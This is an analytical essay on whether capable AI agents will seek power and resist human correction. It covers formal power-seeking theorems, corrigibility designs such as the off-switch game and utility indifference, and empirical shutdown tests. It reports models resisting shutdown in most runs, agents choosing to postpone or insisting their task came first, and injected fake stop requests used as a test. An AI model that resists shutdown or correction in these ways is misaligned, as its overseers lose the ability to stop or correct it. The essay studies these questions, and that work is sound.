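Let V*_R(s, γ) be the total discounted reward that an agent with reward function R would collect from state s if it acted perfectly. Averaging this over many possible reward functions measures how well the state would serve a range of goals. Turner and colleagues make two adjustments. They subtract R(s), because the agent is already in that state and can't influence its reward, and they rescale the result so that it doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1. Power is then

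POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)],

where E is the average over possible reward functions.

Suppose the shop agent can either shut down for good or carry on and then settle permanently into selling mugs, candles or teapots. We don't know its reward function, so we treat the reward of each final state as an independent random number between 0 and 1. The expected reward of shutdown is 1/2. If the agent carries on, it can pick whichever of the three businesses has the highest reward. The highest of three such numbers is 3/4 on average, so the agent's power is 3/4 before it picks, compared with 1/2 after shutdown.

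This is close to what Levinstein and Rushing call goal-agnostic power, and it does not measure control over things that matter to people.

### Counting goals

Roughly, the main theorem is that keeping options open tends to be optimal. Suppose we can relabel the states so that the futures available after one action include a copy of those available after another. The first action then leaves the agent with at least as many options as the second, and it is optimal for at least as many ways of assigning rewards to states.

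Suppose the four final states in the shop example have the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 in some order, and nothing else matters to the agent because it will stay in its final state indefinitely. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders. The agent prefers to shut down only if shutdown has the value 3, which leaves 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to arrange the other values. In the other 18 orders, it prefers to carry on.

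The proof works by swapping values. An agent that likes shutdown best might value shutdown at 3, mugs at 2, candles at 1 and teapots at 0. Swapping the value of shutdown with that of mugs, candles or teapots gives an agent that prefers to carry on. Each of the 6 orders with shutdown first therefore has 3 counterparts with another outcome first.

Turner and colleagues proved only that at least half of the orders favour the action with more options. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli raised this to at least three quarters for a small example from the earlier paper. They also extended the results beyond perfectly optimal agents to "retargetable" ones, whose choices change when somebody changes their goals in suitable ways.

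The relabelling condition is hard to satisfy exactly, but a weaker one is enough if the agent maximises only its long-run average reward. Turner and colleagues apply this version to Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game enters a single final state, but a player who stays alive can reach thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, although most of them look nothing like the game's score.

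"Most" here counts every permutation of the rewards equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers are more likely to specify some reward functions than others, and that they usually try to specify good ones. The state with the most power is also not always the best place to go. Power is an average, so a state that is extremely useful for a few goals can have more power than one that is slightly better for most goals.

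### Shutdown and catastrophe

One of Thorstad's three objections to these theorems is that they are about avoiding shutdown. Someone who thinks we could simply switch off a system that was trying to take over might learn from them that it would resist. But they don't show that it would try to take over in the first place, which Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents with γ close to 1 would accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. But they write that nobody yet formally understands if, when or why power-seeking agents tend to disempower others.

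One could try to fill the gap by arguing that an agent needs resources to keep its options open, and that people might use those resources to take its options away. Thorstad replies that getting rid of people could also reduce the agent's options, because it would have fewer others to interact with. He adds that an agent can seek power, in the theorem's sense, to benefit humanity or save the whales.

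He is right that the theorem doesn't support SCALE. But CORRECTION requires only a claim about how agents respond to people who intervene, and a theorem about shutdown could help establish that claim.

### How many states a shutdown has

Thorstad next objects that the result depends on how the model represents shutdown. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a place an agent can enter but never leave. Inside, the agent can move freely between many harmless states, such as counting sheep.

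Suppose Dreamland has ten final states and the shop agent can still choose between mugs, candles and teapots outside, making 13 final states in all. If they all have distinct values and we count every order equally, the best state is in Dreamland in 10 out of every 13 orders, or about 77 per cent. The method that showed most agents avoiding shutdown now shows most agents entering Dreamland.

Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with a dilemma. If they accept the result, they must also accept that we could remove the danger by telling AI systems about Dreamland. If they say that a sophisticated agent would notice that the ten states are practically the same, they have given up drawing conclusions by counting states.

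The second answer is clearly better, because an agent that wants profit makes none in any of the ten Dreamland states. If those ten states must have the same value, they count as one, and the agent again prefers to carry on in three quarters of cases. But the same question arises about the other three states. An agent that wanted to calculate digits of π might not care whether it sold mugs, candles or teapots. If those three states also had to share a value, only two distinct values would be left, and the agent would prefer to carry on in only half of cases.

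A defender could reply that people mostly give AI systems goals about the outside world, and that an agent can affect the outside world much more if it is running. This seems plausible for an agent with a broad strategic goal. But it is an assumption about what the agent wants, and the theorems were attractive because they seemed to need very few such assumptions.

### Whether possible goals predict actual ones

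The most serious objection is that counting permutations doesn't show what a trained agent values, because the agent acts on its own goal rather than on the goals we get by permuting its values.

Thorstad considers a person who can help an old lady cross the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and who values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Only 6 of the 24 ways to assign these numbers to the four actions make helping her the best choice. The shop example has the same proportions, but nobody would infer that this person had a three in four chance of becoming a criminal. Adding more crimes to the list would increase the number of assignments that favour crime, but would hardly make the person more dangerous.

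The person's values came from an upbringing that made some permutations much more likely than others, and training does the same for an AI system. Thorstad thinks that even imperfect training would probably teach a superintelligence that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. The argument doesn't require that much optimism. If training favours some goals over others, the theorem doesn't show which ones, so it supports neither his optimism nor the opposite view.

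### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to account for training in the theorem. They start from the training-compatible goal set, which contains the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour during training was optimal. In the game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the set includes goals that reward getting the coin and goals that reward reaching the end.

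Suppose the agent enters an unfamiliar situation in which it can shut down or carry on, and none of the states it can reach from there occurred in training. Its behaviour during training can't depend on the values of these new states, so we can swap those values as much as we like and the resulting goal will still be compatible with the training.

From here, the argument runs much as it did for the shop. If a goal makes shutdown optimal, we can swap the value of shutdown with that of another new state to get a goal that makes the agent carry on. If n suitable states are available, at least

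n/(n + 1)

of the training-compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown. With three such states, this is again three quarters.

A state is suitable if the agent can return to it repeatedly and gives enough weight to future rewards. In this model, the agent receives the reward for shutdown only once but can receive the reward for the other state on every visit. If the agent needs four steps to reach a state and then stays there, the discounted number of visits is γ³/(1 − γ), which exceeds one when γ is above about 0.68. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that no reward is negative. Without this assumption, the agent could prefer shutdown to a long series of negative rewards.

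The result counts only goals that training leaves possible, which addresses the objection that counting goals ignores training. It shows that perfect behaviour during training isn't enough to predict what an agent will do about shutdown in an entirely new situation. But it assumes that training is equally likely to produce any of the goals it leaves possible.

The CoinRun results give a reason to doubt this. When researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran on to the end of the level. If training had picked randomly among all the goals that fitted, we would expect their behaviour to vary much more, so training seems to have strongly favoured a simple goal close to the intended one. A similar preference could make an AI system either more or less likely to accept shutdown than the formula suggests.

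Krakovna and Kramar would like to see several assumptions relaxed, including the random choice and the complete break with the training states. The complete break is probably unrealistic for an agent trained on many tasks that end when a person says so.

### An agent with random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent, Sia, has random goals, and asks how much would follow. Sia's desires assign a number to every possible way the world could turn out, and each number is an independent random draw. We have no reason to expect any number to be higher than another, and each is as likely to fall a given distance above the average as below it.

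In a single choice between two actions, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either. Gallow therefore looks at choices between several actions and calls a choice biased if Sia is more likely to prefer one action than any of the others. With ten actions, the favoured one would only need a probability above 10 per cent. He finds three such biases.

Sia is biased towards actions that leave less to chance. Suppose one action has a guaranteed outcome, while two others each lead to one of four different outcomes with equal probability. Each gamble's value is the average of four random numbers, so it tends to be middling, whereas the guaranteed outcome is more often very good or very bad. If the numbers follow a bell curve, the action with the guaranteed outcome is the best of the three about 40 per cent of the time, and each gamble about 30 per cent.

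The agent is also biased towards keeping its present desires, as Bostrom predicted. The argument in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, if correct, would count against this bias.

The last bias is towards actions that give the agent more choices later. In the shop example, carrying on is such an action because it lets her choose between three final states.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources. An action that secures one of these may also leave the agent with more choices, but it doesn't have to. For example, if the shop agent signs a ten-year lease, it acquires premises but has fewer choices afterwards.

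A small bias is also not enough to support Bostrom's conclusion. Gallow points out that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he would rather spend the time on other things. An agent that wants to bring you milk as soon as possible has no reason to gather resources first, because that would delay the milk. He concludes that the three biases at best weakly support the claim that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

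Some people have answered that acquiring resources would have much smaller downsides for a superintelligence. Gallow replies that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so this answer assumes something about the superintelligence's desires. He has a point about downsides such as having to deceive people. But the time a project takes and its chance of failing also depend on the agent's abilities, and a more capable agent could reduce both, whatever its goals. That would make resources more attractive for many goals, though we still wouldn't know how many.

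### Which options power can rank

Tarsney is more sympathetic to convergence and tries to state precisely what is true in it. He uses finite decision trees, in which the agent's choices and chance events lead step by step to a final outcome. The agent maximises expected utility, and its utility function is random. Every permutation of the utilities is equally likely, no utility function is ruled out in advance, and the agent almost certainly prefers some outcomes to others. Unlike the theorems about reinforcement learning, his results don't assume that the agent adds up rewards over time.

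At each point in the tree, the agent can choose among lotteries, or probability distributions over outcomes, by following different strategies. One point gives the agent more power than another if it offers a wider range of lotteries, and Tarsney gives four precise definitions of "wider".

| The more powerful position offers | How often a random agent chooses it over the other |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other offers, and more | More than half the time |
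| Lotteries that extend beyond the other's in every direction | Practically always |
| A relabelled copy of the other's lotteries, and more | Not necessarily more than half the time |
| Lotteries that extend in every direction beyond a relabelled copy of the other's | More than half the time |

The traveller with taxi money fits the first row because she can still take the bus and can also do things the other traveller can't. Something that makes an agent a little more effective at everything, as money or computing power might, is closer to the second row.

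The third row is weaker because having more options after a choice doesn't always make the agent more likely to make that choice. In one of Tarsney's examples, going up leads to three outcomes with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). Going down gives a choice between two lotteries over the same outcomes, (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the first two outcomes turns the lottery for going up into the first of these, so going down offers a copy of that lottery and an extra one. But the agent will go up if it prefers the first outcome to the second, and down if it prefers the second. These preferences are equally likely, so the agent is as likely to go up as down despite the extra lottery.

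Survival and resources can therefore be convergent in a precise sense. If an agent that stayed alive could always do nothing and get the same result as if it had been destroyed, survival would never reduce its options. Tarsney acknowledges that this is an idealisation. Most real choices close off some possibilities and keep others open, so the first two definitions will rarely rank the options. The two that allow relabelling can rank more pairs of options but still leave many unranked.

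He also proves that no definition of power could rank every pair of positions and still predict what a random agent is likely to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any single outcome, leaving the other nine with a probability of 1/9 each. In the other, it can raise the probability of any single outcome to 1/4, leaving the rest with a probability of 1/12 each.

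An agent that is easy to please might value nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0. It prefers to rule out the bad outcome, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 11/12. An agent that is hard to please might value one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0. It prefers to make the good outcome more likely, which gives it an expected utility of 1/4 instead of 1/9. Which position looks more powerful depends on which kind of agent we expect, and not knowing an agent's goals gives us no basis for expecting either kind.

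### Near absolute power

This problem matters less for an agent that could get almost complete control. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can choose any possible lottery over outcomes, so no other position would be better for it, whatever it wants. Small changes in the available lotteries produce only small changes in expected utility, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive.

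The two kinds of agent would still accept different risks to gain absolute power. Suppose both can currently raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4. They can try to gain absolute power, but if they fail, they get the outcome they like least. The hard-to-please agent currently has an expected utility of 1/4, so it would accept up to a 75 per cent chance of failure. The easy-to-please agent already has an expected utility of 11/12, so it would accept at most about an 8 per cent chance of failure. As success becomes more certain, more agents would try. Carlsmith found the same when he compared an AI's best rogue option with its alternatives.

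Tarsney contrasts this with a world like the present one, in which even the most powerful people can't hope for anything close to absolute power. Trying to gain more power is often risky and may rule out a quiet private life. In such a world, he thinks, convergence may be of relatively little help in predicting what AI agents will do. Much therefore depends on whether an AI could ever gain absolute power.

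### Agents that learn before they choose

In most of these theorems, options look valuable only because we don't know which agent we are dealing with. Each agent in the shop example knows exactly what it values and what its actions will do, so one that wants to sell mugs gains nothing from the chance to sell candles or teapots.

An agent that has to replan doesn't know which means will best serve its goal, even if the goal is fixed and clear. Suppose the shop agent wants profit and expects to find out by spring whether mugs, candles or teapots sell best. If it treats the profit from each as an independent random number between 0 and 1, its expected profit is 1/2 if it commits to one product now and 3/4 if it waits until it knows. These are the same numbers as before, but they now measure what options are worth to one particular agent.

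Levinstein and Rushing's goal-robust power matters in this situation, and Tarsney shows how information can add to it. An agent that acquires free information loses none of the lotteries available to it, because it can always act as if it hadn't learned anything. It may gain some, because it can choose differently depending on what it learns. But it can use the information only if it can still act when the information arrives, which gives it another reason to stay switched on and keep some money.

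Thorstad's objection about permutations has less force here, because the probabilities come from the agent's own evidence and not from a count of possible agents. But that evidence may favour stopping. If the agent's final goal is to do what its owner wants, her instruction to close the shop is strong evidence about which option serves that goal, so it would make no sense for the agent to treat shutdown as one random number among four. If the agent instead wants profit but is already fairly sure that mugs are best, waiting is worth much less.

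The theorems also leave out most of the time and effort that deliberation takes. Turner and colleagues prove their results for agents that act optimally and observe the whole state of their environment, and they acknowledge that even superhuman policies in complex environments are rarely optimal. Turner and Tadepalli's extension to retargetable agents relaxes the optimality condition. But an option is useful only if the agent notices it and has time to evaluate it. Gallow points out that having more options makes deliberation take more effort, so an agent may reasonably prefer fewer. The committed agents in the Tileworld did well partly by ignoring new options.

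The theorems leave out other agents, which is their most important omission for human control. The ghosts in Pac-Man are part of the environment's fixed rules, but a shop owner may change the locks when she sees what her agent is doing. An agent that openly collects options may therefore end up with fewer. Gallow also notes that having more options than others can cause resentment and competition.

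One agent can also have power without taking it from another. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could choose the toppings just by suggesting some. Each has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. He thinks power is at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, but he leaves the question of when seeking power means taking it from others to future work. An agent that would close the shop as soon as its owner asked could have many options without reducing hers.

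## Why human correction can become an obstacle to the plan

A shop agent that models whatever affects its profits also models its owner, because she can change its instructions, lock its bank account or switch it off. CORRECTION is the claim that such an agent will plan around her intervention as it would around anything else that might go wrong. Its goal gives it no reason to treat people differently from other obstacles unless the goal includes deferring to them.

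Suppose the agent expects to make £10,000 this year if the shop stays open and nothing if it closes. There is a 30 per cent chance that the potter will go bankrupt and bring the shop down with him. Paying a second potter £500 to be on call would reduce that chance to 10 per cent, so expected profit would rise from £7,000 to £8,500. Now suppose that the potter is safe, but there is a 30 per cent chance that the owner will decide to close the shop, and some step costing £500 would reduce it to 10 per cent. The calculation is exactly the same. In general, a step that costs c is worth taking if

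d × (value of continuing − value of stopping) > c,

where d is how much the step reduces the chance of an interruption. It makes no difference to this formula whether the interruption is a bankruptcy or a person's decision.

The same reasoning applies to attempts to alter an agent. The agent would judge the change by its present goal, as Omohundro's chess robot did. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues point out in *Corrigibility* (2015) that it would do so even if it fully understood that its programmers meant to give it a different goal.

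Soares and colleagues add that simple programs don't have this problem, because they can't consider doing anything except shutting down when somebody presses the button. The incentive matters only once a system can consider options such as talking people out of pressing the button. Even then, other motives may outweigh the incentive, as they did for Carlsmith's honest employee. Most answers to CORRECTION are therefore proposals to design an agent so that the incentive disappears or is outweighed.

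### Forbidding the best option

One simple proposal is to forbid the agent from interfering with its owner's decisions. But if you forbid the option an optimizer ranks highest, it takes the next best, which may have the same fault. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem.

Suppose, for example, that a company wants its director to keep as much as possible of a £100,000 bonus. If it pays her a salary, she keeps £60,000 after tax. If it lends her the money and never asks for it back, she keeps £99,000 after legal fees. If Parliament bans such loans, the company's next-best option is to pay her in gold bars, of which she keeps £97,000 after the dealer's commission. If Parliament bans gold as well, the company can pay her in wine, and she keeps £94,000. Each ban removes an option, but the company still ranks the rest by how much the director keeps, and the taxable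 salary is far down the list.

Parliament would do better to tax anything of value that people receive for their work. That rule describes the harm itself, so it also covers wine and any other form of payment the company's accountants devise. But somebody then has to judge what counts as valuable and whether she received it for her work.

*Nearest unblocked strategy*, a page on the AI alignment site Arbital, describes a hypothetical AI with the goal of making people happy. Its programmers discover that it plans to give people heroin, so they add a penalty for that. The AI switches to cocaine, then to a new drug that isn't on the forbidden list, then to paying people to administer heroin, and later to advertising heroin. After each change to the rules, it behaves well for a while, until it becomes capable enough to find another option.

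According to Arbital, this is foreseeable if the system searches for whatever serves its goal, the world contains too many similar options for anyone to list, and nobody can state exactly what people value. Running a shop meets all three conditions. Noughts and crosses doesn't meet the second, because we can check every square and see that none is a near-copy of the centre. Chess doesn't meet the third, because its rules define winning exactly.

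Arbital recommends listing permitted strategies rather than forbidden ones. An agent that may order only from three approved potters can't do anything very surprising, but it also loses some of the adaptability that made it useful, because it can't switch to candles when all three close.

Soares and colleagues reject penalties for deceiving the programmers or blocking the shutdown button. They compare this approach to fixing a toaster that burns the bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. The agent would still have its reason to resist, and it would also have a new reason to look for forms of influence that don't meet the definition of deception. The researchers think it is a mistake to build a system that carries out this search, even if we expect the search to find nothing.

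One commenter on the Arbital page doubted that sensible people would ever build an AI to maximise something while forbidding certain bad methods, because the approach looks obviously doomed. This is a fair point about current language models, whose developers don't write down a goal and a list of exceptions. But developers do train models against faults they have observed, and only tests can show whether this training removes one behaviour or teaches the model the norm that behaviour violated.

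### The off-switch game

A better design would give the agent its own reason to let people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes one such reason. In the game, a robot's goal is to do whatever is best for a human, but it is uncertain what that is. It can bypass her and act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

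Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Switching off is worth 0. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

If it defers to somebody who always judges correctly, she allows the action when it is good and switches the robot off when it is bad. The expected value is

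0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot does better by deferring because her decision tells it something it didn't know. Now suppose she judges correctly only with probability q. She allows a good action with probability q and a bad one with probability 1 − q, so deferring is worth

0.6 × q × 10 − 0.4 × (1 − q) × 10 = 10q − 4.

Deferring is worth more than 2 only when q exceeds 0.6. If she is right 90 per cent of the time, deferring is worth 5. If she is right only half the time, it is worth 1, and the robot should act without asking.

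With these symmetrical stakes, the threshold equals the robot's own confidence whenever that confidence is at least one half. If the robot thinks the action is good with probability p, and the human judges correctly with probability q, acting is worth 10(2p − 1) and deferring is worth 10(p + q − 1). Deferring is better exactly when q is greater than p, so the robot should defer only to someone who is more likely to be right than it is.

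An agent that is certain of its objective gains nothing by deferring to a human. If it is sure that an action is worth +10, acting gives 10, while deferring gives 10q, where q is the probability that the human allows the action. Deferring is worse if there is any chance that she mistakenly stops the action, and otherwise the two are equal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this more generally, and also prove that an agent with any real doubt about whether the action is good always does better by deferring to a perfectly rational human.

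For less than perfect people, they derive a formula. Suppose the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Its incentive to defer is then

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π is the probability that she allows the action, π′ is how quickly that probability rises as the action becomes more valuable, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and her choices depend closely on what is good for her. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random.

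CORRECTION assumes that the robot treats the human's decision as evidence about what it should be doing. If the robot instead models her like lightning, as something that switches it off with some fixed probability, then she is no different from a bankrupt potter, and waiting can never be better than both alternatives.

An AI should not always let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not give the toddler an off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* therefore explains when obedience makes sense but does not guarantee it, and a very capable agent might come to see its owner as we see the toddler. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the game to imperfectly rational people and similarly finds that the robot leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the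 person wants.

Designers can't solve the problem by making the agent as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot with more doubt than the evidence justifies has a stronger incentive to defer but produces less value, and that the loss grows as it has more actions to choose from. A shop agent that asked about every order would be easy to correct but would save its owner little work. They also assume that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn what she wants another way, it might prefer to keep running until it had.

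Soares and colleagues had already argued that uncertainty about goals isn't enough. They imagine programmers who tell an AI to maximise people's internal satisfaction and let it work out what satisfies them. The AI would be unsure whether to use opiates or stimulants, but certain that it should drug people. Even if the programmers objected, Soares and colleagues would expect it to resist being switched off. For uncertainty to help, it has to cover the mistake people want to correct, and people can't always predict that mistake.

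### Making an agent indifferent to shutdown

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction, doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, repairs its safety measures or reports that they are broken, and keeps correction possible as it changes itself or builds other systems. They study this using a shutdown button as a simplified model of correction, and don't expect anyone to attach one to a real agent.

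Giving the agent a fixed reward for shutting down doesn't work. If the shop agent expects £10,000 from trading and values shutdown at £5,000, it will spend money to stop the owner from pressing the shutdown button. If it values shutdown at £15,000, it will spend money to get her to press the button, and might even misbehave so that she does.

A method called utility indifference adjusts the reward so that the two cases are always equally good. Let U_N be the agent's ordinary goal and U_S a goal that rewards shutting down properly. The agent receives U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S + f if somebody does, where

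f = E[U_N | not pressed] − E[U_S | pressed].

The term f adds to the agent's utility what it expected to gain by carrying on, and subtracts what it expects to gain by shutting down. The agent shuts down when somebody presses the button, and it won't give up any utility just to change the chance that someone presses it.

But the agent also won't pay anything to keep shutdown working. Suppose the shop agent writes a program to control the forklifts in a warehouse, and it would cost £1 to make them stop when the owner presses the button. The agent won't spend the pound, because its compensation depends on the profit it would make if she never pressed the button.

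The agent can also gain by arranging when the button is pressed. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so it expects 5 if it just watches. If it builds a device that presses the button after every tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so the agent's expected score when the button isn't pressed rises to 10. The adjustment then gives it 10 after tails as well. More generally, the agent has a reason to get itself shut down whenever things go badly.

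In 2015, Soares and colleagues concluded that no known proposal met all their requirements, and they weren't sure how to state those requirements. An agent that put its owner's control above everything else might spend the shop's money checking again and again that it could still shut down. An agent that made only reasonable sacrifices to stay corrigible would still have to reject some good plans, such as using cheaper forklifts that nobody could stop. "Shut down" also needs a definition, because a system constructing a building might endanger people if it suddenly stopped controlling the machinery.

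### Having no preference about how long to run

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved that an agent's incentive to interfere with its shutdown button follows from fairly modest assumptions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) explains that five of the theorem's six conditions are familiar principles of consistent choice, such as that an agent preferring A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The sixth is that the agent cares about the results of its actions and not about whether it tampered with the button. Such an agent will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button pressed.

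In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley proposes to remove the preference by training agents not to prefer any course of events over one of a different length. The shop agent could prefer a profitable week to an unprofitable one, but it would have no preference between running for a week and running for a year, however profitable either was.

Lacking a preference is different from being indifferent. If you are indifferent between two £10 notes, you'll choose whichever one comes with an extra penny, but if you can't decide whether to become a lawyer or a musician, you probably still can't decide when the law firm adds £100 to its offer. If an agent lacks a preference in this way, making a longer run slightly more attractive won't cause it to start resisting shutdown, so its designers don't need to calculate an exact compensation.

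In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proves that this pattern of preferences, together with other conditions, leads to what he calls Neutrality+. Roughly, the agent plans as well as it can for each length of time it might run, while ignoring how its choices affect how long it runs. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines the idea with the off-switch game and argues that safe agents need both uncertainty and incomplete preferences.

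Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested a training method for this in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. Some of their agents moved around small grids collecting coins and could make a run longer by pressing a button. The training gave an agent less reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length, so it learned to choose between lengths at random. According to Thorstad, the agents scored close to the maximum for both randomness and usefulness.

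Thorstad objects that this measure of usefulness leaves out a loss. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run or ten in a long one. An ordinary agent would make the run longer and collect ten. An agent that chooses each length half the time collects 5.5 on average. This second agent still gets a perfect score, because each run is compared only with the best run of the same length. The loss can be as large as you like if longer runs offer enough coins. Thorstad notes that Cullen and colleagues recognise the problem.

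The loss arises only when the agent can affect how long it runs. If the owner alone decides that, the agent can still make the best use of whatever time she gives it. But some useful adaptations keep an agent running. For example, a shop agent of this kind would have no reason to renew its own hosting contract just to stay in operation, so someone else would have to remember to renew it.

### Giving the agent less to lose

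Designers could also keep the ordinary kind of goal but give it a time limit. If the agent cares only about this week's profit, it loses nothing when its owner switches it off on Friday evening. If she switches it off on Wednesday, it loses two days' trade, which may be too little to justify resisting. A time limit therefore reduces the value of continuing in the formula above, but that value doesn't reach zero until the task is over.

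Limits on scope work similarly. An agent that only chooses mugs and leaves the money, contracts and staff to other people has fewer plans that her decisions could upset. A limit on quantity is less reliable, as in Bostrom's example of an agent that recounts its 32 paperclips.

These limits make an agent worse at the tasks people would want a strategic agent for. Suppose £500 spent on advertising in January brings in £2,000 in March. An agent that cares only about January's profit will see a £500 loss and won't buy the advertising. The owner can plan the year herself and give the agent one task at a time, but then she is doing the long-term planning she wanted the agent to do.

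In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues go further and propose building AI that isn't an agent at all. Their system, Scientist AI, would have no plans of its own for human correction to obstruct. It would help human researchers and could also serve as a guardrail against AI agents that other people build.

The drawback is that somebody else must act. A Scientist AI might tell the owner that the potter is likely to fail and which suppliers would be best, but it wouldn't order any mugs. If she acts on its advice herself, the shop can adapt only as quickly as she does. If she gets impatient and lets other software carry out the advice, the combined system is an agent again. The design therefore works only as long as people don't automate the last step, and competition would strongly tempt them to.

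### What happened when testers told agents to stop

In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested whether existing models stop when told to. Thorstad considers a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues the most comprehensive test of shutdown resistance. In it, thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems and learned partway that they would soon be shut down. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

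When the prompt told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its resistance to 2 per cent. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that clearer instructions about how to shut down eliminated the resistance in the three leading models they tested. Thorstad concludes that much of the problem was ambiguity, because the testers had told the models to complete a task and given them no reason to stop.

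He is probably right, but this also fits CORRECTION quite well. When the instructions contained only a task, the most capable models usually treated the shutdown as an obstacle to it, but most of them deferred when the instructions also asked for deference.

A larger test removed some of the ambiguity. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) took recordings of agents at work, inserted a request to stop and observed what each model did next. The agent could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its trusted operator. The researchers ran 63,000 tests across seven models. The models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of cases on SWE-bench Verified and 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2, both coding benchmarks, and in 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' conversations.

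Biyani and colleagues also ran the test without the signature check. In another experiment, they put unauthorised stop requests in the data the agents were reading, and the correct response was to keep working. The table shows the results on Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Didn't comply, with signature check | Didn't comply, without signature check | Stopped for an unauthorised request |
|---|---|---|---|
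| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

An agent that stops for anybody is easy to correct but also easy to sabotage. Claude Fable 5 complied every time it could check who was asking, and almost never stopped for an unauthorised request. Its 23 per cent figure therefore seems to reflect caution about unverified messages more than reluctance to stop. This suggests, encouragingly for designers, that some apparent resistance disappears when an agent can tell who has authority over it.

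Doubt about authority doesn't explain every failure, since about 61 per cent of the failures on SWE-chat came after the agent had received confirmation that the request was genuine. Some of these were probably due to confusion, because in nearly a fifth of the failures the agent agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing. In about a quarter, it said that the task came first. In one case, Kimi K3 was told that the budget was nearly used up and that it should stop, but it decided that it had to hurry and apply its fix before the money ran out.

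The jobs in these tests were all limited coding tasks, so a narrow goal evidently doesn't guarantee that an agent will stop. On SWE-bench, failures rose from 0.3 per cent early in the recordings to 1.2 per cent near the end, and more agents said they were nearly finished. We would expect this from an agent that gets credit only for a completed task, because an interruption reduces its expected credit most when it is close to success. But failures fell towards the end on Terminal-Bench and stayed roughly level on SWE-chat, so the pattern isn't general.

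Biyani and colleagues gave the agents goals only through instructions, so their results provide little evidence about models that acquired goals of their own in training. Such models might behave differently.

### Whether models have already learned to defer

Most of the models complied nearly all the time, perhaps because they have learned from human norms that people are entitled to stop them. Thorstad defends a similar view. He gives the example of his dog, which prefers to eat what it picks up on a walk, but prefers to drop it when he tells it to. He thinks Thornley's theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it for anything, and that a request can change those preferences in two ways.

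People rarely demand an emergency stop without a reason, so a shutdown request should make an agent that cares about the consequences more worried that carrying on will lead to disaster. An agent that respects people's wishes will also view tampering with a button differently once someone has asked it to shut down, so the sixth condition of the theorem no longer holds.

Thorstad also thinks that norms carry over to new situations. If you came across an unattended albino snake, you would know not to steal it, even if you had never been in that situation before. He expects the same of a model that has learned what theft is, so he rejects Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that training is equally likely to produce any goal consistent with it. He writes that his dog doesn't always do what he wants, "but he will not eat me", and his argument likewise doesn't require a model to be perfectly obedient.

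Language models give us strong reason to doubt that every capable planner will resist correction. They learn a great deal about authority, promises and consent before anybody gives them a task, and their test results are much better than we would expect if they treated every interruption as an obstacle to get around.

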